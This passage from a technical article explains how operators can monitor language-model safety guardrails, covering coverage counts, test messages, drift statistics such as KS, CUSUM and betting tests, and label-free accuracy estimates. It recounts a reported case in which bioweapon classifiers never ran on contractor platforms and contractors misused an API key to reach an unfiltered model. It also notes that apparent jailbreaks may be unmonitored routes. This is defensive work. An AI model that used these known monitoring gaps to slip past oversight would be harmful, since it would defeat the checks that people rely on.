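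A change like this also makes the operator's old measurements misleading. The block rate falls by design, so traffic from before the change is no longer a good reference sample. The test set's labels also go out of date. Suppose the old policy prohibited 1,000 items in the test set and the new one permits 60 of them. If the retrained guardrail passes those 60 and catches 846 of the other 940, its recall under the new policy is 90 percent. An operator still using the old labels would calculate 84.6 percent and might start looking for a fault.

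The opposite mistake is a guardrail that still enforces the old rules. The operator can check for this by running the guardrail on only the items whose correct label has changed. If the verdicts are the same as before, the new policy has not reached the guardrail. This check requires a record of the policy version behind each label. It doesn't cover borderline cases that the policy writers did not think of, and it can't show whether the new policy is a good one.

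### Guardrails that do not run

A guardrail can also fail because the software around it never sends it the traffic. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed this failure on its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but those classifiers checked none of the messages on these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, and many of the vendors that hired them lacked screening that could stop people who might want to build such weapons.

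The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the affected messages later without going back to the raw transcripts. User reports would not have helped, since the gap could produce only misses. Monitoring for changes over time would not have helped either, because the classifiers had never run on these platforms and there was no normal period to compare with.

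After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations contained information that might have both harmless and harmful uses.

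Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The review makes large-scale misuse seem unlikely, but that finding depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 can recognise. Reading the 62 flagged transcripts can reveal false positives, but not harmful conversations the model missed. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

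*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) also quotes a passage saying that, because of a misconfiguration, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data "had not filtered transcripts for several model generations without anyone noticing". In another incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic found out through an outside tip. thezvi remarks that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may have found a path on which they don't run.

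### Comparing requests served with requests scored

Comparing the number of messages the model has answered with the number the guardrail has scored requires no labels. If the model has answered a million and the guardrail has scored 994,000, someone should be able to explain the other 6,000. In Anthropic's case, the comparison would have shown about 133 million exchanges answered and none scored.

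The operator has to make the comparison separately for each route, meaning each path by which messages reach the model. Here is an invented day at the hypothetical service:

| Route | Served | Exempt | Scored | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 800,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Business customers | 194,000 | 0 | 194,000 | 0 |
| Vetted security researchers | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Contractors' rating tool | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
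| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 994,000 | 3,000 |

The guardrail scored 99.4 percent of all messages, which looks reassuring on a dashboard, although it never ran on the rating tool.

Guardrail systems normally exempt some users. Anthropic vets some users by hand and lets them use models whose output the classifiers do not restrict, and its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes three levels of access with reduced blocking for qualifying security professionals. A coverage count therefore has to separate deliberate exemptions from faults. It should identify exemptions from a separate list of approved accounts, with the amount of traffic the operator expects from each, and not from the flag that switches the guardrail off. If it used the flag, any message flagged by mistake would count as exempt. At Anthropic, relying on the flag would have made the whole gap look like deliberate exemptions.

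The count of requests served must also come from outside the guardrail's own log. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosure, suggests that an independent service record each request before it goes through, with an identifier and the configuration version. A program can then match incoming and outgoing records and report any gaps. The post also recommends keeping logging on whenever someone switches blocking off, so that the guardrail could still score messages on exempt routes without stopping them. These proposals come from engineering practice. The post gives no data on how many faults they catch, and it acknowledges that they add complexity and need maintenance.

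Preventing such faults is better than counting them afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls that would stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic was still building these controls in August 2026.

A guardrail can have full coverage and still produce useless scores, for example by giving every message a 0.01. Coverage also doesn't measure what happens after scoring, so the application might receive a score of 0.99 and show the user the reply anyway. And if the software cuts off long messages before scoring them, each one still counts as scored, even if the harmful part came at the end.

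### Empty replies that count as scores

Sometimes the guardrail runs but returns nothing usable. Leong tested reasoning models as monitors by prompting them for a safety score. These models reason in hidden text before they answer, and that text counts towards the reply's token limit (a token is a word or piece of a word). With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores out of 100. They used up the limit on reasoning and returned empty replies, which the software read as a default score.

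If the default is 0, the application passes every message and logs a long series of confident "safe" verdicts. If it is above the threshold, the application blocks everything and users complain within minutes. These models are no longer current, but the same thing could happen with any model whose reasoning counts towards a tight limit.

A looser limit can be worse in one respect, because the guardrail then appears to work. In Leong's tests, o3 returned valid scores for half of the simple harmless prompts at a limit of about 46 tokens, but needed about 117 to do the same for harmful prompts ending in an automatically generated attack string. At a limit of 80 tokens, it would have scored most of the harmless prompts and failed on most of the attacks. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the harmful content rather than from the length of the prompts or the attack string.

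A high share of valid scores can hide a large drop in recall when failures are concentrated among harmful messages. Suppose the hypothetical service's guardrail returns no valid score for half of the 2,000 harmful messages and for 0.1 percent of the 998,000 harmless ones. There are then 1,998 invalid replies, and 99.8 percent of scores are valid. If the application passes messages without a valid score, the guardrail now catches only 900 of the 2,000 harmful messages, which halves its recall to 45 percent. An alarm set to go off when the valid share drops below 99 percent would miss this failure.

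Leong recommends treating empty replies as failures. The application could retry with a higher limit or hold the message until it has a score. The operator should count invalid replies before any code replaces them with a default, or the measured share of valid replies will always be 100 percent. The operator can also look for an unusual number of messages with exactly the same score. These measures don't detect well-formed but wrong scores.

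### Test items with known answers

The operator can test the whole system at once by sending messages whose correct verdict it knows. If a plainly harmful test message gets an ordinary reply on some route, something on that route is broken. The cause might be a guardrail that isn't running, a default score, a wrong threshold or an application that doesn't act on the verdict. The blog post about Anthropic's disclosure recommends sending these messages regularly and treating the defence as compromised as soon as one gets through. Sending one obviously harmful message a day on the contractors' platforms would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap within the first week.

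Test messages have to go through the live system, unlike the fixed test set, which someone may rerun on a separate copy of the guardrail with the correct settings. They also have to come from an account without special rights. If the operator has exempted its test account from blocking, or sends the messages from an internal address that the software treats differently, the result applies only to that account. The test should include harmless messages, because a guardrail that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. Some messages should score close to the threshold, since a small shift in the scores changes their verdicts first.

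A few test messages can miss a fault that affects only some servers. The routing bug behind the complaints about Claude in August 2025 initially affected about 0.8 percent of requests to one model. If a similar bug sent 0.8 percent of messages past a guardrail at random, 100 test messages would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one that got through. The operator would need about 370 for a 95 percent chance. Comparing the number of requests served with the number scored is a better check for faults this small, provided that the bug leaves the affected messages without a score.

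Operators can't send test messages through a route they have forgotten. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not include the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a team that tested every route on its list might have skipped them. The list should therefore start from the traffic on the model servers, including traffic that no team has claimed. Even with a complete list, a guardrail can pass every test and still miss a growing share of real harmful messages, because its users don't write like the people who wrote the tests.

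## Detecting change in the stream of scores

Test messages cover only what the testers thought of, but the guardrail also scores every message from real users, and an operator can watch those scores without labelling any messages. The scores often change when users start writing in a new way or a supplier's upgrade changes the underlying model. A monitor can compare recent scores with a reference sample from a period when the guardrail was believed to be working normally, and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

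### The largest gap between two samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples without assuming anything about their shape. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of the reference sample at or below it, does the same for the latest scores, and takes the difference. The KS statistic is the largest difference:

D = largest value, over all scores x, of | share of latest scores ≤ x − share of reference scores ≤ x |

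Here is an invented example with 100 scores in each sample:

| Score x | Reference scores at or below x | Latest scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 62% | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 85% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 97% | 0.02 |

If no other score gives a larger gap, D is 0.18. A single test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. At that level, the gap between two samples of n scores must reach about 1.36 × √(2/n) to trigger an alarm. For samples of 100, the threshold is 0.19, so a gap of 0.18 is slightly too small.

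When the samples differ in size, the formula becomes 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). If the recent sample stays at 100 scores and the reference sample grows to 500, the required gap falls to 0.15. In one of Leong's experiments, rephrased harmful prompts gradually grew to 30 percent of the traffic. The KS monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 runs with a reference sample of 100 scores, and in all 10 with a sample of 500.

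A larger window (the set of latest scores) lets the KS test detect smaller changes. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a gap of 0.06 is enough, but the old scores take longer to leave the window after a sudden change. Short windows are therefore better for large, abrupt changes and long windows for small, lasting ones. The test is most useful for large, unexpected changes, since it works whether the scores rise, fall or spread out.

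### False alarms from repeated checks

The 5 percent figure applies to a single test, but a monitor tests repeatedly. A monitor that checks every hour with a 1 percent false alarm rate would run 720 checks in 30 days and raise about seven false alarms. If the checks were independent, fewer than one month in 1,000 would pass without a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem on simulated data with an ordinary statistical bound set to fail 10 percent of the time. The bound behaved as intended when they checked it once, but when they checked it after every new observation, the chance of at least one failure soon rose well above 10 percent.

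The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the checks. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the month to 5 percent limits each hourly check to an error rate of about 0.007 percent. The gap between two samples of 100 must then reach about 0.32, instead of 0.19, to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this is more cautious than necessary because it ignores the similarity between successive checks.

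An operator can also set the alarm level by replaying normal traffic. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest KS value in each stream, and put the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. This accounts for the overlap between windows. But the 97th percentile of 50 values depends almost entirely on the top two, so the alarm level is imprecise. Measured false-alarm rates ranged from 2.0 percent for one guardrail to 9.5 percent for another.

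Those rates apply to streams of 500 messages. The hypothetical service with a million messages a day processes 2,000 such streams daily, so at the same rates it would have between 40 and 190 false alarms a day. An operator should replay weeks of traffic, if possible, and report false alarms per month. The replay should keep conversations intact, because messages from the same conversation tend to get similar scores and 100 of them contain less information than 100 unrelated messages.

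### Why rare harm hardly moves the distribution

If harmful traffic at the service doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, only 0.2 percent of messages change from harmless to harmful. The two cumulative distributions can therefore differ by at most 0.002, even if the guardrail separates harmful from harmless messages perfectly. Setting 1.36 × √(2/n) equal to 0.002 gives n of about 925,000. The service needs 22 hours to collect that many scores, and the reference sample has to be just as large.

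A test this sensitive also detects almost any other change in traffic, so the operator would probably get an alarm every weekend. If tax questions grow from 1 to 3 percent of traffic in the spring, that alone can move the score distribution by up to 0.02, ten times as much as the doubling of harmful traffic.

The KS test is poorly suited to detecting a rise in harmful traffic because it uses the same alarm level across the whole range of scores. That level has to allow for random variation in the middle of the distribution, where variation is greatest. Harmful messages mostly affect the top end, where very few scores fall and random variation is much smaller than the alarm level allows for. An operator can do better by counting only the high scores, for example the number of blocks per hour.

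### Adding up small changes

The service normally blocks about 283 messages an hour. If harmful traffic rises by 20 percent, that becomes about 298. An increase of 15 is hard to notice, because hourly counts vary by about 17 through chance alone, but if it continues all day, it adds up. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule keeps a running total of such differences:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + latest value − normal value − allowance)

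The allowance makes the total drift back towards zero when nothing has changed. It is commonly set to half the smallest change worth detecting, which makes it 7.5 blocks here. If the total starts at 0 and the next four hours bring 290, 305, 281 and 312 blocks, the hourly totals are 0, 14.5, 5 and 26.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level.

With that level at 90, the service would get a false alarm about every 34 days and would detect the 20 percent rise after about 12 hours. Checking each hour separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take more than two days. These estimates assume that the counts vary only by chance. Real traffic also varies with the time of day and the day of the week, so the normal value for 9 a.m. on Monday should come from the same hour on earlier Mondays. Detecting a fall in blocks requires a second total that adds up shortfalls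 instead of excesses.

CUSUM works best for small changes that persist, provided the operator has some idea of their direction and size. It can also use the scores directly. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, developed a version for detecting a change in prevalence. It multiplies a running value by a number that depends on each new score:

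multiplier = a × score + b × (1 − score)

Here a is the new prevalence divided by the old one, and b is the same ratio for the share of harmless messages. For a rise in prevalence from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, a score of 0 multiplies the running value by 0.998 and a score of 1 doubles it. If the value falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1 before the next message. This is the CUSUM rule with multiplication in place of addition. It requires calibrated scores.

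Such a rule would detect the change much sooner than the KS test. Even using only the hypothetical guardrail's verdicts, it would detect the doubling of harmful traffic after about 80,000 messages, or two hours, with at most about one false alarm a month. Using the scores would usually be faster still, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same verdict.

Evans and G'Sell tested their method on records of feverish patients in Vietnam, simulating an outbreak that raised the share with dengue fever from 30 to 68 percent. With one false alarm per 500 patients on average, a monitor that used a classifier's probabilities detected the outbreak after about 26 patients, compared with about 12 for a monitor given every true diagnosis.

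The method assumes that sick patients have the same symptoms as before and only their number changes. In a separate simulation, the average detection delay was 29 observations when this held, but 184 when the two groups also became impossible to tell apart. Similarly, when a new jailbreak spreads, harmful traffic rises while its scores fall. On the hypothetical day when recall fell to 70 percent and harmful traffic rose to 2,571 messages, total blocks changed by only three, so a CUSUM of blocks would not have detected the change.

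### A bet against normal traffic

Betting tests come with a guarantee about false alarms that holds however often someone checks. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that scores will be higher than their normal average. After each message, the gambler's money changes as follows:

new money = old money × (1 + bet × (score − normal average))

The gambler has to choose the size of each bet before seeing the score. If the average is still normal, the game is fair and no strategy can be expected to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a gambler who starts with one dollar ever reaches 100 dollars is then at most 1 percent, even if the game never ends. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm at 100 dollars and have at most a 1 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm.

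Suppose a guardrail gives harmless messages a score of 0.01 and harmful ones 0.9, and that 4.5 percent of messages are normally harmful, so the average score is about 0.05. With a bet size of 2, a harmless message multiplies the money by 0.92 and a harmful one by 2.7. In normal traffic, the money typically shrinks by about 3 percent per message. If the harmful share rises to 10 percent, the money typically grows by about 2.5 percent per message and reaches 100 dollars after about 190 messages.

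That assumes the change comes at the start. After 1,000 normal messages, the gambler would have less than a trillionth of a dollar left and would need more than 1,600 messages of the new traffic to trigger the alarm. Varying the size of the bets reduces such losses. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test reaches the alarm level. This weakens the guarantee: a level of 100 dollars ensures only that false alarms are at least 100 messages apart on average. To average at most one false alarm a month, at 30 million messages a month, the level has to be 30 million dollars. But the money grows exponentially once the traffic changes, so the delay in the example rises only from 190 messages to about 710.

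The operator has to estimate the normal average, which weakens the guarantee. In Leong's simulations of 500 harmless messages, between 0 and 0.8 percent of streams produced a false alarm when the average was known exactly, and between 1.0 and 4.5 percent when it was estimated from 500 earlier scores. Ordinary daily cycles also break the assumption behind the guarantee, because if the average rises every evening, the gambler can win by betting on that normal rise.

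Leong reported that the betting test was better than KS at detecting weak changes, but withdrew that claim after giving both tests the same reference scores. KS then detected the change sooner in 8 of 12 combinations of guardrail and change. The main reason to choose a betting test is that it controls false alarms under continuous checking, which is most useful when the normal average is stable and well measured.

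### What Leong's benchmark measured

Leong's benchmark is the most detailed test of score monitoring on guardrails among these studies. Its 800 simulated runs covered every combination of four guardrails, five types of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source. A run counted as a success only if the KS monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change.

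By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8 percent. It raised an alarm in every run, but the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, which came too early, on the unchanged stream, or both. Successful alarms came an average of 39.7 messages after the change with a window of 100, and 45.6 messages after it with a window of 200.

Delays also varied with the combination of guardrail and change. These are Leong's averages over both window sizes, rounded to whole messages:

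| Guardrail | Rephrased prompts | Singlish | Long harmless text around a harmful passage | Public jailbreaks | Attack strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The first two are small classifiers, and the other two are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Detection took longest on rephrased prompts with ShieldGemma and on attack strings (machine-generated text added to a prompt to fool a classifier) with DeBERTa. An operator who replaces one guardrail with another should therefore set the alarm level from scratch.

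The delays were short largely because the prompts switched abruptly to mostly harmful ones. Forty messages after the switch, 40 percent of a 100-message window came from the new source. At the hypothetical service, a window of 100 contains 0.2 harmful messages on average, and doubling harmful traffic raises that to 0.4. The share of windows with no harmful messages falls from four in five to about two in three.

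Some alarms in the benchmark were reactions to harmless text. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each long text, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised alarms, mostly because the harmless filler differed from the reference prompts.

Leong also simulated weaker changes, in which a fixed share of the traffic came from the new source. KS with a window of 100 detected at least 80 percent of these changes only when that share reached 20 percent. CUSUM did so at 4 percent, after about 930 messages. That was the lowest share tested, but it is still 20 times the share of harmful traffic at the hypothetical service. At 12 percent, CUSUM detected every change after an average of 88 messages, while KS detected 55 percent and took about 1,400. These delays are probably optimistic, because the simulation used artificial scores and started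 each monitor at the moment of the change.

Changes in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong ran a KS monitor calibrated on prompts from one dataset on a mixture that also included code, creative writing and longer conversations, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6 percent. For CUSUM, one run of this experiment gave false alarms almost every time and another showed hardly any increase, and Leong could not explain the difference. CUSUM's advantage on weak changes makes it worth testing on the operator's own traffic, but it may not work there.

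Score monitoring works worst on attacks that fool the classifier. Leong collected 22 prompts with attack strings that had fooled DeBERTa and streamed them through the monitor. Those that still had their attack strings scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless messages, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 streams. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, and a monitor on those scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 streams. With so few prompts, neither figure is a reliable detection rate, but the monitor did worse with DeBERTa because it had only the scores, and it could not separate harmful messages from harmless ones that scored the same.

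Tests on embeddings can detect some changes that don't appear in the scores, because a guardrail may represent two messages differently and still give them the same score. One such test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares how similar embeddings are within each of two samples with how similar they are across the samples. In Leong's experiments, it detected all 120 changes at the first opportunity, with false-alarm rates of 0 to 10 percent depending on the guardrail. But embeddings also reflect subject, language and style, so on live traffic an MMD monitor would probably react to even more harmless changes than one based on scores.

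### Separate monitors for parts of the traffic

A large change in a small group can be hard to detect in the total. Suppose 1 percent of the service's messages, or 10,000 a day, are in Singlish, and the guardrail's recall on them falls from 90 to 30 percent. If 20 of those messages are harmful, the guardrail now catches 6 a day instead of 18. Daily blocks in Singlish, including false positives, fall from 68 to 56. Total blocks fall from 6,790 to 6,778, but chance alone moves them by about 80. If each CUSUM is set to give one false alarm a year on average, a CUSUM of daily blocks in Singlish would detect the fall after about five days, while a CUSUM of total blocks would take more than three months.

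The same reasoning applies to customers and to types of harm. Xin and colleagues' global measure, for example, missed an increase in identity attacks. An operator whose guardrail returns a separate score for each category, as OpenAI's moderation service does, can monitor each score separately. Monitoring each business customer separately can show that a change comes from one company's new app, which may save the team from searching all the traffic for a cause.

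Monitoring the guardrail's two verdicts separately can show whether misses or false blocks are rising. Sandoval and Topcu run a separate CUSUM for each verdict, using estimates of whether the guardrail was right. Their method detected the same 100 simulated campaigns as KS monitoring, slightly earlier but with more false alarms. The first alarm always came from the monitor for "safe" verdicts when they added harmful material that the guardrail tended to pass, and from the other monitor when they added harmless material that it tended to block. An operator without such estimates can still watch the scores of passed messages. If more of them fall just below the threshold, the guardrail may be narrowly missing something new.

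Each added monitor produces its own false alarms. A team that uses a separate monitor for each of 13 types of harm, 10 languages, 45 customers and 2 verdicts has 70 monitors. If each gives one false alarm a month, the team gets more than two a day. Monitoring every combination would take 11,700 monitors, most of which would receive too few messages to detect a change.

The Bonferroni correction works here too. To keep the total to one false alarm a month, each of the 70 monitors can raise only one every 70 months. This stricter limit slows CUSUM only moderately, because its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For a group with 10,000 messages a day, detection is about a third slower. Leong's system also allows for the slightly more lenient Šidák correction, which assumes independent tests. The monitors for Singlish and for fraud are not independent, because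 they share some messages. The gain would be tiny anyway, since with 70 tests and a total error rate of 5 percent, the error rate per test is 0.073 percent under Šidák and 0.071 percent under Bonferroni.

### Investigating an alarm

Most drift is harmless, so a team could reasonably object that a drift monitor will waste its time. A more noticeable change is not necessarily more harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a program that recognises handwritten digits on images that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them, or had the digit moved. Moving the digit looks like the mildest change to a person, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the program's accuracy.

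Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the error rate itself and warn only when it has risen by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method also designed to detect excessive losses quickly while limiting false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in errors grows. But Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs true labels for at least some of the traffic. An operator who has few labels can use score monitors to decide where to collect more.

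An alarm should therefore start an investigation, not a retraining run or an automatic change of threshold. Leong likewise recommends treating alarms as triage signals. The quick checks come first: whether the guardrail is scoring every route, returning valid replies, and still getting the same results on the fixed test set. The team can then find out which languages, customers or types of harm changed, and at which scores. If the largest gap is at 0.02, the change is mostly among messages scored as clearly harmless. New harmless traffic is a likely explanation, although successful attacks can score that low too. A gap near the threshold is more urgent because small changes in score there change verdicts. In either case, someone should read and label some of the messages behind the gap.

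The number of alarms the team can investigate should determine how sensitive the monitors are. If the team has time for two a week but its 70 monitors together produce two false alarms a day, everyone will soon learn to ignore them. It might be better to set high alarm thresholds for most groups and lower ones for the few types of harm where a miss would be most serious.

If the new traffic turns out to be harmless and the guardrail handles it well, the team should add it to the reference sample, or the alarm will keep going off. For long-running monitors, Leong suggests a rolling reference sample, such as the past 30 days of scores. But a guardrail that gets slightly worse each week may never differ much from its own recent past. Keeping an older, fixed sample alongside the rolling one guards against this. Someone should label part of any new traffic before it enters the fixed sample, since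 otherwise the guardrail's misses become part of what counts as normal.

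## Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm from a score monitor shows that the scores have changed, but the guardrail may be as accurate as before. Several methods estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled traffic. They start from labelled messages from an earlier period, for which the guardrail's accuracy is known, and assume that something about the traffic or the guardrail has stayed the same since. The operator gets a daily estimate for very little money, but it can be badly wrong if the assumption fails, and the operator may not be able to detect the error from the unlabelled traffic.

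### Adding up the scores

If a guardrail's scores are calibrated, 100 messages that each scored 0.02 contain about two harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.5 the guardrail passes all 100, so the operator should expect about two misses among them. Confidence-based performance estimation applies this reasoning to every message. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which uses the method on a classifier of objects in the sky, gives formulas that amount to this for a guardrail:

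estimated misses = sum of the scores of all passed messages

estimated catches = sum of the scores of all blocked messages

estimated false blocks = sum of (1 − score) over all blocked messages

Suppose five messages score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The guardrail blocks the first two, which gives an estimated 1.5 catches and 0.5 false blocks. The other three add up to an estimated 0.5 misses. Estimated recall is 1.5 out of 2, or 75 percent.

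The method assumes that the scores are calibrated on today's traffic, and for a guardrail this matters most for the lowest scores. On a normal day, the hypothetical service passes 993,210 messages, of which 200 are harmful, so the average score of a passed message should be about 0.0002. If the average is instead 0.001, a score hardly anyone would call a mistake for a harmless message, the method estimates 993 misses, almost five times too many. Calibration this fine is also hard to check, because a labelled sample of 10,000 passed messages would contain only about two harmful ones.

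### A cutoff for confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) can work even when the scores are not correct probabilities. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed it as a way to predict a classifier's accuracy on new data. It uses the classifier's confidence in its chosen label. For a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5, that is the score for a blocked message and one minus the score for a passed one. The algorithm has three steps:

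1. Run the guardrail on labelled reference messages and calculate its error rate.
2. Find the confidence cutoff for which the share of those messages below it equals the error rate.
3. Run the guardrail on current traffic. The share of messages below the same cutoff is the estimated error rate.

For example, if a guardrail gets 50 of 1,000 labelled messages wrong and exactly 50 of its verdicts have confidence below 0.8, the cutoff is 0.8. If 90 of its verdicts on the next 1,000 unlabelled messages fall below 0.8, the estimated error rate is 9 percent. The verdicts below the cutoff don't have to be the wrong ones. ATC assumes only that their number stays equal to the number of errors as the traffic changes.

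This works well on many benchmarks. Garg and colleagues found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, and on Amazon reviews its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Its average error was 7.1 points on public comments labelled for toxicity, the test closest to a guardrail. Averaging the classifier's confidence was off by 11.0 points on the same comments, even after calibration on the reference data.

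ATC's accuracy estimates were worst for images of new kinds of objects within familiar categories. The version that usually performed best was off by 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 4 to 10 points when the kinds of objects were the same as in training. A similar change might occur when a guardrail trained on older types of fraud encounters a new type of scam.

Even an error of 1.6 points is far too large for the hypothetical service. Its guardrail gives the wrong verdict on 0.52 percent of messages on a normal day and on 0.56 percent after recall falls from 90 to 70 percent, so an estimate of overall accuracy would have to be correct to within a few hundredths of a point to reveal the fall. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses confidence for the narrower task of detecting a drop in performance, but a drop in overall accuracy this small would be hard for any method to detect.

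### Recall is harder to estimate than accuracy

Recall can also be estimated directly. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ATC and related methods do this on three image-classification tasks in which some classes were much rarer than others. The tests covered 197 changes to the data, such as corrupted images and photographs of skin lesions from other institutions. The existing methods were off by an average of 6.6 points for accuracy and 20.4 points for recall. The recall error is about as large as the hypothetical service's fall from 90 to 70 percent.

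Li and colleagues blame the use of the same correction for every class. A classifier trained on unbalanced data tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. A single correction can make average confidence match average accuracy while leaving the confidence wrong for both groups. They instead fit a separate correction for each predicted class. For ATC on a guardrail, that means one cutoff for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. Across the methods they tested, separate corrections reduced the error to 5.8 points for accuracy estimates and 15.0 points for recall estimates.

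Accuracy would probably be even harder to estimate for a guardrail. In Li and colleagues' two artificially unbalanced datasets, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, while harmless messages at the service outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1. The cutoff for "safe" verdicts would have to match an error rate of 0.02 percent, and a labelled sample of 100,000 passed messages would contain only about 20 errors for setting it.

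Combining signals helps somewhat. Li and colleagues got their best estimates by averaging the results from several measures of confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) found that methods using both confidence and dispersity (how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes) generally did better than methods using only one of them. Dispersity seems less promising for guardrails, though, because a guardrail should put more than 99 percent of messages in one class, and evenly spread verdicts would be a bad sign.

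*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that most of these methods take all their evidence from the model they are evaluating, so when new data biases that model's predictions, it biases the evidence too. The paper adds evidence from a second, general-purpose model.

### Disagreement between models

Several classifiers can do well on the reference messages but disagree on today's messages. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and it may be the guardrail. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor based on this idea, called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring).

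D3M first trains the classifier with a last layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each item instead of a single one. Random draws from that range act like the predictions of many slightly different classifiers, so there is no need to train each one separately. The main classifier's prediction comes from the average.

The operator then calibrates the monitor on normal data that the classifier was not trained on. For each of many random batches, a program counts how often each set of draws disagrees with the main classifier and records the highest disagreement rate. In live use, it does the same for a batch of new items and raises an alarm if the highest rate is unusually large compared with the recorded ones. For example, if 95 percent of normal batches stay below 3.8 percent disagreement, a new batch with 6 percent would raise the alarm.

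Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where they knew the classifier had become less accurate, with the false-alarm rate set to at most 10 percent. With batches of 50 items, D3M detected the drop in accuracy 69 percent of the time on heart-disease records from different hospitals, 74 percent on a newer collection of everyday images and 99 percent on tissue slides. With batches of 10, these rates fell to 38, 40 and 89 percent. The heart-disease results varied a lot between runs. An older method, Detectron, did better on the first two datasets with batches of 50, but it needs the original training data and has to train new models during monitoring.

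D3M's results on harmless drift may matter more to an operator. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths in hospital, then ran it on later patients. The patient data changed over time, but the model remained about as accurate. They report that D3M raised few alarms, while monitors that measure the distance between datasets raised many. A guardrail operator would also want few alarms when tax season changes the traffic but not the guardrail's accuracy.

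D3M's guarantees assume that the correct label for each item stays the same. If the operator changes the policy, the variants may all keep applying the old rule and so still agree. The method also fails if the variants can disagree with the main classifier as much on normal data as on the new data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that its chance of detecting a harmful change is then roughly no better than its false-alarm rate, no matter how many items it is given. This failure is less likely when the main classifier is more accurate.

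### Predicting the guardrail's errors

A second model can also learn directly from the first model's past mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes an error estimator, a model trained to predict how wrong the main model will be on each item. Predicting errors can be easier than the main model's own task. If a guardrail fails mostly on Singlish, the error estimator only has to recognise Singlish, without judging whether the text is harmful.

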